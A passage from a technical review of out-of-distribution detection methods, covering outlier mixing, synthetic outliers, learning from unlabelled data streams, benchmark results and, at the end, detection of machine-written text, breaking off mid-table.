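This applies the established technique of mixup to outliers. The method relies on the assumption that a mixture of two classes belongs to neither, provided that the mixing weight w isn't too close to 0 or 1. An even blend of a bus and an apple, for example, is not a picture of either.

Their version, diverseMix, gives more weight to the outlier that looks more known to the current network. If S₁ and S₂ are the two scores, the average value of w is

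exp(S₁/T) / [exp(S₁/T) + exp(S₂/T)],

and the actual value varies randomly around it. With the setting T = 10, an outlier that scores 10 points higher than its partner gets 73% of the weight on average. The blends therefore stay closer to the outliers that the network has not yet learned to reject.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the ImageNet pool as the outliers, the average FPR95 was 16.3% without mixing, 12.6% with ordinary mixup and 8.5% with diverseMix. Adding random noise to the outliers or masking small patches of them, neither of which changes their content, made detection slightly worse. The effect of random colour changes is unclear because the paper gives an FPR95 of 24.4% in one table and 14.5% in another.

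Mixing also helped with text. When the known inputs were film reviews and the outliers came from Wikipedia, blending word embeddings lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.3%.

A blend can fill gaps between kinds of outlier, but it only overlays existing pictures, so it can't show the network an object that no picture in the pool contains. This may explain why, on ImageNet-200, DiverseMix lowered the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 55.0% to 48.6% on far inputs but not on near inputs, where it went from 59.1% to 59.8%. Yao and colleagues suspect that the blends mostly represent far inputs.

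These papers don't show whether DOS or diverseMix is better. Both papers tested POEM with CIFAR-100 as the known data, the ImageNet pool and the same type of network, but POEM's FPR95 was 6.9% in one and 15.1% in the other. Differences in training or test images evidently affect the results as much as the methods do.

### Synthetic features around the known classes

A designer with no pool of outliers can make them from the known data. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), by Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), makes them in the network's feature space. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, draws many samples from it and keeps the least probable ones. The network then learns to give these artificial features a higher energy than real ones.

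When a class follows a Gaussian in a space with many dimensions, even its least probable samples lie close to the class. In 512 dimensions, the least probable of 10,000 samples is only about 12% farther from the centre than a typical one, with distance measured in standard deviations. The synthetic outliers therefore form a thin shell around each class, which is useful for learning a tight boundary if the Gaussian fits the class.

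Real features may not follow a Gaussian distribution, and a successor by Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) does not assume that they do. It finds known examples that are relatively far from their nearest neighbours, which suggests that these examples lie at the edge of their class. It then adds noise to their features and keeps the new points farthest from the known data.

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) reports results for VOS with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Compared with the energy score of an ordinary network, VOS lowered the average FPR95 on four kinds of unknown image from 71.8% to 62.8%. It helped most with house numbers (66.9% to 43.2%) and textures (79.0% to 57.6%), but made detection worse on one set of scene photographs (59.8% to 73.6%).

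Synthetic features vary in every direction around a class, but only within the features that the network already computes. If the network ignores the shape of ears, a synthetic point contains no information about ear shape either. And because no image corresponds to that point, it can't train the earlier layers to detect ear shape.

### Synthetic images near the boundary

An image generator can provide such details. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes SynOOD, which starts from an image from a known class and replaces its subject while keeping the setting.

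Given a photograph of a panda, SynOOD first uses a language model that accepts images to list everything except the main subject, such as bamboo, leaves, a railing and a tourist. A diffusion model repaints the photograph with this list as its prompt, and an ordinary image classifier computes the energy of the result. SynOOD then calculates how changing the diffusion model's starting noise would affect this energy, adjusts the noise and generates the image again, three times in all. As the formulas are written, each adjustment lowers the energy, so the classifier scores the image as more like a known one even though the prompt has removed the panda.

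The synthetic images then serve to adjust CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector compares each input with the names of the known classes and with a large set of other words, called negative labels. Its score is

S(x) = similarity to known names / (similarity to known names + similarity to negative labels).

Training pairs each synthetic image with the negative label that fits it best. CLIP's image encoder stays unchanged, and a single layer added on top is trained on the synthetic images and selected known ones. A separate step moves the representations of the negative labels closer to those of the synthetic images.

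SynOOD raised AUROC by 2.80% and lowered FPR95 by 11.13% compared with existing methods. The known data was ImageNet-1K, and the unknown data consisted of photographs of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. Because these test images were real photographs, the network must have learned more than how to recognise generated pictures, although that would have been enough to separate the two groups in training.

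SynOOD adds near outliers that few collections contain, such as an image of a panda enclosure without a panda. Because it creates each outlier from an image of a known class, it is unlikely to produce a scanned invoice or the grey frames from a broken camera.

### Learning from unlabelled inputs in use

All of these outliers are guesses about what a system will receive in use. A deployed system receives actual outliers, but they are unlabelled and mixed with known inputs. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) showed that such a mixture is enough to find the best detector.

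Let p_in be the density of known inputs, p_out that of the unknown inputs, and π the share of unknown inputs in the stream. The density of the unlabelled data is then

p_mix(x) = (1 − π)·p_in(x) + π·p_out(x).

Dividing by p_in(x) gives

p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π·p_out(x)/p_in(x).

The right-hand side rises with p_out(x)/p_in(x) whenever π is above zero. Ideally, then, an ordinary binary classifier that separates labelled known inputs from unlabelled ones ranks all inputs exactly as the optimal detector would. Training it doesn't require the value of π or labels showing which of the unlabelled inputs are unknown.

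In the earlier example, known inputs follow N(0,1) and unknown inputs follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1). Suppose the unknown inputs follow N(2,1) and make up 10% of the stream. An input at 2 is then 1.64 times as common in the stream as among the known data, while an input at −2 is only 0.90 times as common. The detector can therefore learn from the stream which side the unknown inputs are on, and reach the best AUROC, 0.921, compared with 0.855 for the density score.

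Scott and Blanchard tested this on standard two-class datasets, treating one class as unknown. They used half of each test set as the unlabelled data and the other half to measure performance. On the splice dataset of DNA sequences, where many unknown inputs lie among the known ones, the AUROC was 0.946 with the unlabelled data and 0.425 without it. On the waveform dataset, where only 10% of the unlabelled data was unknown inputs, the AUROC was 0.893 with the unlabelled data and 0.824 without it.

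When unknown inputs are rare, a small difference in how many inputs a classifier accepts can be a large share of the unknown ones. Suppose two classifiers have the same false alarm rate, but one accepts 0.1 percentage points more of the unlabelled inputs. If 1% of the stream is unknown, the extra acceptances amount to 10% of all unknown inputs. If the stream contains no unknown inputs, the two classes have the same distribution and the classifier's output is arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard therefore suggest adding a few uniformly distributed points, so that the classifier then relies on density.

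They also show how to estimate the share of unknown inputs. If a detector flags a share a of known inputs and a share b of unlabelled ones, then

π ≥ (b − a)/(1 − a),

apart from sampling error. A detector that flags 5% of known inputs and 14% of the stream implies that at least 9.5% of the stream is unknown.

This relies on the strong assumption that the known inputs in the stream follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the known inputs have changed, as in Balachandran's tests, a detector may flag more of them, and the formula then indicates unknown inputs even when there are none. Similarly, a classifier trained to separate old labelled photographs from a stream taken with a new camera can do so using only the differences between cameras.

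### Filtering the mixture

Later methods apply the same idea to deep networks. WOODS, by Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), trains a network to flag as much of the unlabelled data as possible while limiting false alarms on labelled known inputs and preserving classification accuracy. SAL, by Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), tries to pick out the unknown inputs from the unlabelled data, then trains a binary classifier to separate them from the labelled known inputs.

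SAL selects candidate outliers from unlabelled inputs using gradients, which describe how the network's weights would have to change to fit an input better. For each unlabelled input, it takes the network's predicted class as the label and computes the gradient of the loss. It then subtracts the average gradient of the labelled known inputs, finds the direction in which the differences vary most, and selects the inputs whose differences lie far along that direction.

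Medix also uses gradients, but it takes the median of the unlabelled gradients separately for each weight and measures how far the result lies from the average gradient of the known inputs. It then calculates how much leaving out each unlabelled input would shrink this distance, removes the inputs with the largest effect, and repeats until the improvement is small. The removed inputs become the training outliers.

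Suppose that, for a single weight, five known inputs have gradients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two unknown inputs have gradients of 9 and 10. The median of all seven is 1, while the average of the known gradients is 0. Removing the input at 10 lowers the median to 0.5, but so does removing the known input at 2, because a median depends only on order. The method can distinguish known from unknown inputs only by combining many weights for which the unknown inputs tend to fall on the same side of the median.

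Abbas and colleagues prove loose limits on the filter's mistakes. Even with unlimited data and well-separated gradients, the limits are π/(1 − π) for the share of known inputs wrongly removed and (1 − π)/(2π) for the share of unknown inputs missed, where π is the share of the data that is unknown. If π is 40%, the filter could remove up to two thirds of the known inputs and miss up to three quarters of the unknown ones. If π is 10%, the second limit is 450%, so it doesn't constrain the share missed. The theorems also apply to an ideal filter that would be too slow to compute.

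The choice of filter greatly affects detection. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, Medix had an FPR95 of 0.16%. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier with outliers picked for their low top softmax probability, the FPR95 was 35.4%.

The average FPR95 over five kinds of unknown image was 5.4% for Medix, 6.7% for WOODS and 46.4% for the best-known nearest-neighbour method, which uses only known data. The test conditions were favourable to Medix and WOODS because half of the unlabelled images were unknown, far more than most systems would receive, and these unknown images came from the same collection as those in the test.

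### When future unknown inputs are different

Learning from a stream assumes that future unknown inputs will resemble those that have already arrived. Abbas and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, again using CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown test images. The table gives the FPR95 with house numbers in the unlabelled data and with assorted web photographs in their place.

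| Method | With house numbers | With other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 2.86% | 68.80% |
| WOODS | 0.17% | 69.41% |
| Medix | 0.16% | 41.29% |

Medix did best at this threshold, although its AUROC in the second case was close to that of WOODS (0.873 versus 0.868). In the paper's main comparison, ASH, which only edits a trained network's internal signals, had an FPR95 of 21.4% on house numbers without any unlabelled data. Training on the wrong unknown inputs therefore gave worse results than using a good detection score without any.

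A stream provides kinds of unknown input that nobody thought to collect, in the proportions in which they occur, but it can't provide kinds that haven't occurred yet. If one input in 100,000 comes from a camera with a particular fault, a sample of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The designer can keep collecting and retraining, but the system has to receive some examples of each new kind before it can learn from them.

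### Learning the source instead of the content

Known inputs and training outliers usually come from different collections, which may differ in sharpness, compression or colour as well as in content. A network can then reduce its loss by learning to tell the collections apart. If dogs are a known class and foxes are not, such a detector would reject a dog from an unfamiliar source and might accept a fox from a familiar one.

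Outlier pools gathered from the web make this worse because they often contain objects from the known classes. Suppose a tenth of the outliers for a dog-and-cat detector are photographs of dogs and cats. A network that classifies images by content gets these wrong, so the training loss favours one that classifies by source and gets every training example right.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark in which CIFAR-10 is the known data and the unlabelled pool, Tiny-ImageNet, contains both known and unknown objects. The researchers also sort the test images by content, so a detector has to accept a known object even if the picture comes from another dataset.

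Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 50.5% on this benchmark, slightly worse than the 46.0% of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Its AUROC was also worse, at 0.889 compared with 0.929.

Their remedy, predictive sample assignment, divides the pool into known images, unknown images and images to leave out. The network first trains for 30 epochs on the labelled data alone. The method then sets two thresholds from the energy scores of the labelled images. A pool image whose score is more typical of known data than those of 90% of the labelled images joins the known data, with the network's prediction as its class. One whose score is less typical than those of 70% of them becomes a training outlier. The method leaves out the rest and repeats the division in every later epoch. Finally, the network trains again using the last division.

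This puts Tiny-ImageNet pictures on both sides, so the network can no longer separate the two by source alone and is more likely to use the content. The average FPR95 fell to 13.1%. It was 20.5% without the group of ignored images and 19.0% without the final retraining.

The second threshold is generous enough that 30% of the labelled known images would fall below it, so some known objects probably still end up among the outliers. A lax first threshold did more damage. When Peng and colleagues required pool images to look more known than only 60% of the labelled ones, FPR95 rose to 21.2%. It reached 87.4% when they also set a stricter limit for outliers.

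Predictive sample assignment depends on a network that can already recognise known objects in the pool, which is harder with more classes. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it lowered the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 80.1% to 60.4%, but the detector still accepted most of the unknown images.

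## When a few example outliers are enough, and what benchmarks show

Much of the research described so far is motivated by the worry that no set of training outliers can represent the whole unknown class. The strongest evidence against that worry comes from the paper in which Ruff and colleagues introduced the hypersphere loss. On photographs, a plain binary discriminator did as well as their loss, and both needed very few outliers.

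### One class against random photographs

In each experiment, one class of a dataset, such as ships, is the known class. The other classes are unknown and appear only in the test. For training outliers, Ruff and colleagues took random pictures from a much larger collection after removing the test classes. They used 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, and the full ImageNet collection without its thousand standard classes for 30 ImageNet classes.

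With the same network trained on each loss, the binary discriminator reached an AUROC of 0.961 on CIFAR-10 and 0.977 on ImageNet, averaged over all classes and ten runs, compared with 0.959 and 0.973 for the hypersphere loss. On CIFAR-10 it was ahead in seven classes, level in two and behind in one, and no difference exceeded 0.005. The two losses performed almost equally, even though nothing forces the binary discriminator to accept only a bounded region.

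An earlier paper had reported an AUROC of 0.561 on the same ImageNet test for a close relative of the binary discriminator trained with the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies well. Ruff and colleagues got 0.975 with that loss. They had no access to the earlier code, but suggested that the low score might be due to training batches with unequal numbers of known images and outliers.

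On ImageNet, 64 random outliers were enough for the binary discriminator to beat every earlier method, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.857. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers made it competitive with the best methods that use no outliers. Random crops, flips and colour changes gave the network many versions of each outlier, but their content still came from at most 128 images.

Even a single class of outliers can be enough. A network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things that aren't automobiles, although the test contained no beavers. This seems to contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a network trained with cups and skyscrapers as outliers could not reliably reject hamsters.

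Averaging the results across unknown classes may explain part of the difference. When automobiles are the known class, six of the nine unknown classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, and a network that has learned to reject beavers can probably reject those too. If its AUROC is 0.98 on eight of the unknown classes and 0.5 (chance level) on trucks, its average is still 0.93.

### Why one photograph can teach so much

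Ruff and colleagues suggest that each outlier photograph supplies several examples of what the known class does not look like, because a photograph has structure at many spatial scales, from the grain of a surface to edges, parts and the layout of the whole scene. By contrast, a blood pressure reading is a single number, so examples of high readings give a discriminator no information about low ones.

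To test this, they blurred the outliers, which removes fine detail and leaves the coarse structure. With 64 outliers on ImageNet, even slight blurring made the AUROC drop quickly, and with enough blurring the hypersphere loss overtook the binary discriminator. Detection performance on CIFAR-10 fell similarly.

The drop may have another cause. Only the outliers were blurred, so the discriminator could tell them from the known images by sharpness alone. A discriminator that learns to do this will accept any sharp image, including the unknown images in the test.

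In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) later blurred every image in both training and testing. When they trained with the single most helpful outlier they could find for each class, blurring lowered the binary discriminator's AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.699 to 0.685. Training with one chosen outlier differs from training with 64 random ones, but the result suggests that the mismatch in sharpness may have caused some of the original drop.

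Handwritten digits fit the multi-scale explanation better. A digit is a few strokes on an empty background, with little structure at other scales. With letters as the training outliers, the hypersphere loss beat the binary discriminator at every degree of blurring and for any number of letter classes. Liznerski and colleagues found that the binary discriminator needed many letters to do well, while the hypersphere loss was competitive with just one. When they used all the letters, the binary discriminator scored 0.984 and the hypersphere loss 0.982.

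### From a few outliers to one

Liznerski and colleagues also found that, on photographs, the binary discriminator overtakes the hypersphere loss with only about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet and on a dataset of 200 bird species. With fewer, the hypersphere loss did better, probably because it pulls the known images together regardless of which outliers are used. They reported needing 256 outliers rather than 64 to beat earlier methods on ImageNet, because the best competing method had improved to 0.916 in the meantime.

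With a single outlier, results depend heavily on which one is used. The researchers used an evolutionary search to find the outliers that gave the best and worst test results. For ten ImageNet classes, the best outlier gave an average AUROC of 0.793 with the hypersphere loss and 0.755 with the binary discriminator. The worst gave the binary discriminator an average of 0.263, so it usually ranked unknown images as more known than known ones.

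With the hypersphere loss, the best outlier worked about as well as 32 random ones, but nobody could pick it in practice because the search relied on the test results. The worst outliers often had colours similar to those of the known images. Outliers close to the known class, which mining methods such as ATOM look for, may therefore be a poor choice when very few outliers are used.

The results also depend on having a single, fairly uniform known class. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as known and tested on the remaining one, both losses needed more outliers. This setup is closer to that of a typical image classifier, which has many known classes.

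Random photographs helped very little in finding defects in manufactured items, because pictures of cats and trucks don't show what a damaged screw looks like. On the MVTec photographs, the hypersphere loss had an AUROC of around 0.70 and the binary discriminator 0.66, compared with about 0.99 for a specialised method, and adding outliers made little difference.

### No outliers at all

CLIP, the model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, can act as a detector without any further training. Liznerski and colleagues compared each image with two phrases, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If c₁ and c₂ are the image's similarities to these phrases, the score for "unknown" is

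exp(100·c₂) / [exp(100·c₁) + exp(100·c₂)].

An image with c₁ = 0.27 and c₂ = 0.25 scores 0.12, so it counts as a ship. If c₁ falls to 0.23, the score rises to 0.88. They also trained CLIP further as a binary discriminator, using known images and outliers. The table gives the average AUROC with one known class at a time:

| Known data | Hypersphere loss | Binary discriminator | CLIP, no training | CLIP as binary discriminator |
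|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet (30 classes) | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Bird species | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Textures | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.902 | 0.946 |
| Clothing | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.947 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.590 | 0.960 |

CLIP without training beat both losses on everything except digits, where it was only a little better than chance. Some kind of binary discriminator had the best result in every row.

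CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, though, and these probably include pictures of most things in the tests. It needed no example outliers because its training data already covered so much of the unknown class. Liznerski and colleagues are uneasy about this, but they point out that CLIP's developers removed training data that overlapped with other test sets and saw almost no change in performance on average. However, removing duplicates doesn't remove other photographs of the same kinds of object.

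Specialised images are a harder test. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a collection of 3.1 million industrial images, includes a task in which almonds are the known objects. Three detectors based on CLIP generally did worse on this task than methods trained for it.

### A benchmark is also a sample

These experiments show that a few outliers can be enough for the unknown classes in the test, which are only a small, chosen sample.

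Averaging over test sets adds a second choice, because it fixes how much each kind of unknown input counts. The FPR95 figures below are invented:

| Unknown inputs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (far) | 1% | 12% |
| House numbers (far) | 2% | 14% |
| Textures (far) | 3% | 15% |
| Scenery (far) | 4% | 19% |
| Similar objects (near) | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 18% | 20% |

A has the better average, although it accepts four fifths of the near inputs. Near inputs fill one of the five rows, so they count for only one fifth of the average. If they made up 60% of the unknown inputs in use, and the far kinds were equally common, A would accept 49% of all unknown inputs and B 30%. A is the better choice only if fewer than about 24% of unknown inputs are near.

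Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate discriminator on OpenImages. It beat a plain classifier on average but did worse on CIFAR-100 images.

### What OpenOOD found about training with outliers

Zhang and colleagues compared the test sets used in more than 100 recent papers and found hardly any consistency. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, standardizes the test sets and reports near and far results separately. It also keeps the classes of the training outliers separate from those in the test. The two overlapped in the benchmark's first version, which silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

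For the CIFAR datasets, the training outliers are the TIN-597 photographs. Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes missing from Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets, and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. The AUROCs below are averages over three training runs. The relative Mahalanobis score uses no outliers and compares an input's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole.

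| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

Outlier Exposure helped most with near inputs on the CIFAR datasets. On far inputs for ImageNet-200, it did slightly worse than the plain softmax score and much worse than ASH, which needs no outliers and scored 0.939. These results contradict the usual expectation that outliers help mainly with far inputs.

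Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when they resemble the unknown inputs in the test. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, so a network may recognise the source as well as the content. Three other methods that train on outliers did not match Outlier Exposure on near inputs. For CIFAR-100, two of them (0.771 and 0.780) did worse than the plain softmax score.

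No method was best in every test. Among the scores, ASH had the best far AUROC on ImageNet-1K, at 0.957, but it reached only 0.753 on near inputs for CIFAR-10. Progress has also been slower on near inputs than on far ones. On ImageNet-1K, replacing the softmax score with ASH raised the far AUROC from 0.852 to 0.957, but the near AUROC only from 0.760 to 0.782. Without using any outliers, training with AugMix, which adds altered versions of the known images, raised the near AUROC to 0.822, the best in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did not try training with outliers on ImageNet-1K because they had trouble finding images that did not overlap with the test sets.

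### An extra class for apple leaves

A plain extra class can do very well outside the standard benchmarks. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to recognise four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The unknown test images came from three other collections:

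| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes/no output per class, no outliers | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy margin | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

These are AUROCs, so the extra class detected outliers nearly perfectly. It also didn't reduce accuracy on the leaves, which averaged 94.4% over the five classes, compared with 93.4% for the softmax network.

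Shah treats the extra class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the comparison because it assumes labelled outliers from the start. But Outlier Exposure and the energy margin used the same 1,600 outliers and also relied on knowing that they were outliers. A more important difference is that the network with the extra class learned all its classes together, starting from ImageNet weights, whereas the other two methods fine-tuned the finished softmax network at a lower learning rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

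The softmax figure for flowers is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 0.58 but its table gives 0.415. The two add up to almost exactly 1, which would happen if one calculation had reversed the score.

The test was probably easy for a network that had trained on outliers. Shah calls flowers the near case, but the study did not include leaves from other crops or an apple disease absent from the training data, which an orchard system is more likely to encounter. MARVEL, which trained on everyday photographs in a similar way, did little better than chance on unseen eye conditions.

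### Rankings that change with the network

A detector's rank also depends on the classifier it is attached to. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained in several ways on four image datasets. It used distances in CLIP's representation to sort the out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far groups, and looked for the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

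With a convolutional network, the energy and the largest output were the best scores on near inputs, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best on far ones. With a vision transformer, the best scores on middle and far inputs mostly measured how badly a few main directions reconstruct the features. Changing the training objective also changed which scores did best in some cases.

Dividing inputs only into near and far hides some of the differences between scores. For a transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data, eight scores tied for best on far inputs under this division. With three groups, one score was best in the middle group and two others were best in the far group.

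Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict a shortlist of good scores from eight measurements of a network's features and weights, without any unknown data. For a second type of convolutional network, the best score on the predicted shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible result than the strongest fixed choice did. The shortlists contained about eight of the 22 scores, so a designer would still have to pick one. On ImageNet models and transformers, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same length.

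*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that rankings of detectors built on models like CLIP do not transfer either. A benchmark result therefore describes one combination of network, training method, score and test set.

### Holding out a whole collection

A more demanding test keeps an entire source of unknown inputs out of training. Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They fitted detectors to the features of trained classifiers, using known images and examples from several collections of unknown inputs.

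The usual test trains a detector on half of an unknown collection and scores it on the other half. This catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the collection. The stricter test trains the detector only on the other collections and scores it on the one left out.

The table gives the average AUROC on both tests. VarRatio uses no outliers. It compares an input's distance from the nearest class centre with how much its distances from all the class centres vary.

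| Detector | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Linear, on 13 summary statistics | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Small network, on the same statistics | 0.876 | 0.798 | 0.934 | 0.898 |
| Linear, on all features | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.989 | 0.917 |

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the linear detector on all features scored best by far in the usual test but worst of the four on new collections, behind even VarRatio, which uses no example outliers. On ImageNet, it stayed ahead on new collections but lost most of its advantage.

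This isn't ordinary overfitting, because the linear detector lost more than the small network despite having about a thousand parameters to the network's roughly 140,000. The gap between the two tests depended on whether the detector could tell which known class an input was close to. Suppose photographs of flowers tend to land near the class "butterfly". A detector can then learn to reject anything close to "butterfly". That rule works on other flower photographs, but it fails on house numbers and wrongly rejects some butterflies. When Lee and Kang sorted each input's distances so that the detector couldn't tell which distance belonged to which class, the gap shrank.

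The gap also shrank as the training data included more collections, and it was still shrinking when there were no more collections to add. So variety helps, at least in this kind of detector. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection, as OpenOOD does, caused no such gap.

Given these results, part of the high AUROC of Li and colleagues' linear oracle may reflect how recognisable the unknown set was, because they fitted the oracle to the same set they tested it on. In the experiments by Ruff and colleagues, the known images, the outliers and the unknown test images all came from the same larger collection. The discriminator could not exploit differences in source and had to learn from the content, which may be one reason so few outliers were enough. A designer who takes known images from a factory camera and outliers from the web does not have that advantage.

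### Unknown images inside ImageNet

A recent benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), removes the difference in source by taking its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. The candidates were 2,597 images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could agree on a specific class outside the thousand. This left 655 images, including one of a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

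Among all pairings of eight supervised networks with 21 scores, the best had an FPR95 of 64.4%. Even with models that compare images with text, no combination got below 51%. For one of the strongest networks, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on the collection that Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled.

None of the supervised detectors in this comparison trained on outliers, so it is unclear how much outliers would help. The images are also unusually hard, because each had already fooled ImageNet's human annotators. The training images went through the same labelling process and probably contain similar mistakes, in which case the networks have learned to accept some of these fish as rays. The 655 images are even in-distribution in the literal sense, since they come from the process that produced the training data, and only their content makes them unknown. The 64.4% is therefore better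 read as a result for the hardest near inputs than as a forecast for a typical system.

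## Choosing which class to enclose in text and prompt detection

An image classifier's training data determine which inputs count as known. When a detector separates two named classes, such as human and machine-written text, its designer can enclose either one and treat the other as the diverse remainder. The speech detectors described earlier enclosed genuine human speech, while *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) enclosed machine-written text.

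The choice of which class to enclose determines how unfamiliar inputs are labeled, because the detector assigns anything outside the enclosed region to the other class. A detector that encloses genuine speech labels a strange recording as fake. One that encloses machine-written text labels a strange text as human, which avoids flagging a student's unusual style but misses the output of an unfamiliar language model.

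The choice also depends on which class is narrower. Suppose that texts have ten independent, normally distributed features that average zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for machine text and 2 for human text. A detector that scores texts by distance from the centre has an AUROC of 0.980 if it encloses machine text but 0.020 if it encloses human text, because machine texts lie closer to the centre than most human texts do.

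### How narrow machine text looked

Zeng and colleagues measured how spread out each class is by using the language model RoBERTa to turn each text into a feature vector and computing the cosine distance between vectors. This distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. On DeepFake, which contains text from 27 language models and ten domains of human writing, the average distance was 0.30 between machine texts and 0.47 between human texts. On RAID, which includes machine texts altered to evade detection, it was 0.19 between machine texts and 0.87 between human texts.

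These figures partly reflect how the encoder learned its features. On DeepFake, the average distance between a human and a machine text was 1.60, so their features pointed in nearly opposite directions, which would be surprising if the encoder had never learned to separate them. On RAID, the distance between the classes was 0.79, less than the distance between two human texts. This fits better with a compact machine class that has human writing scattered around it.

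### A theorem about unrepresentative human writing

Zeng and colleagues argue that a binary classifier fails because no training sample represents all human writing. Their theorem measures the mismatch with the chi-squared divergence. If P is the distribution of human writing in the training data and P̂ is its distribution in use, then

D = ∫ P̂(x)²/P(x) dx − 1.

D is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as the training share of something common in use approaches zero. (The theorem's statement swaps P and P̂, but its proof uses this order.) Suppose human writing in use is half news and half poetry, while the training sample is 99% news and 1% poetry. Then D + 1 = 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01 = 25.3.

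According to the theorem, for any small Δ there is a classifier whose average loss in training is within Δ of the minimum, but whose loss in use exceeds the minimum by more than

0.9 · q_H · (D + 1) · Δ,

where q_H is the share of human texts. If that share is half, the extra loss in the example is more than 11 times as large in use as in training.

The proof constructs such a classifier by placing its errors where they add little to the training loss. Poems are 50 times as common in use as in training, so the classifier gets an extra loss of 50Δ on each poem and about 0.5Δ on each news article. The extra loss averages Δ over the training data but about 25Δ in use, if the machine texts are also half poetry. The bound is lower because it counts only the human texts.

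The theorem proves that a bad classifier exists, which is much weaker than proving that training finds one. Ordinary training isn't designed to concentrate a classifier's errors on poems. And if D is finite, a classifier that reaches the minimum training loss has no extra loss in use, because D multiplies Δ.

The theorem also gives little reason to enclose machine text in particular. It assumes that any given text has the same probability of being machine-written in training and in use. Where human and machine text overlap, training data that under-represents human poems must therefore under-represent machine poems by the same factor. The argument for enclosing machine text depends on it being better sampled than human text, which the assumption rules out wherever the two overlap.

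A second theorem drops this assumption. If the training data contain only one style of human writing, a human text in another style may be more probable among the machine texts than among the sampled human ones. Even the optimal classifier then labels it as machine-written, just as the discriminator in the blood pressure example classified a dangerously low reading as healthy. This proof also constructs a dataset with the problem, and doesn't show how often real datasets have it.

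### Results on new domains and new models

Zeng and colleagues tried three objectives, each combined with a contrastive loss that pulls similar examples together and pushes human and machine texts apart. Deep SVDD pulls machine texts towards a fixed centre. The energy margin objective trains a classifier to tell the language models apart and treats human texts as the outliers. HRN trains a one-class output for each family of language models and penalises outputs that change too sharply with the input.

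The table compares them with a plain binary classifier and with DeTeCtive, an earlier detector that also uses contrastive learning. The first two columns give results for a test with the same domains and language models as training. The last two give the FPR95 when the test included domains or models absent from training.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | FPR95, new domains | FPR95, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
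| Binary classifier | 0.890 | 75.8% | not given | not given |
| DeTeCtive | 0.956 | 16.1% | 89.2% | 70.8% |
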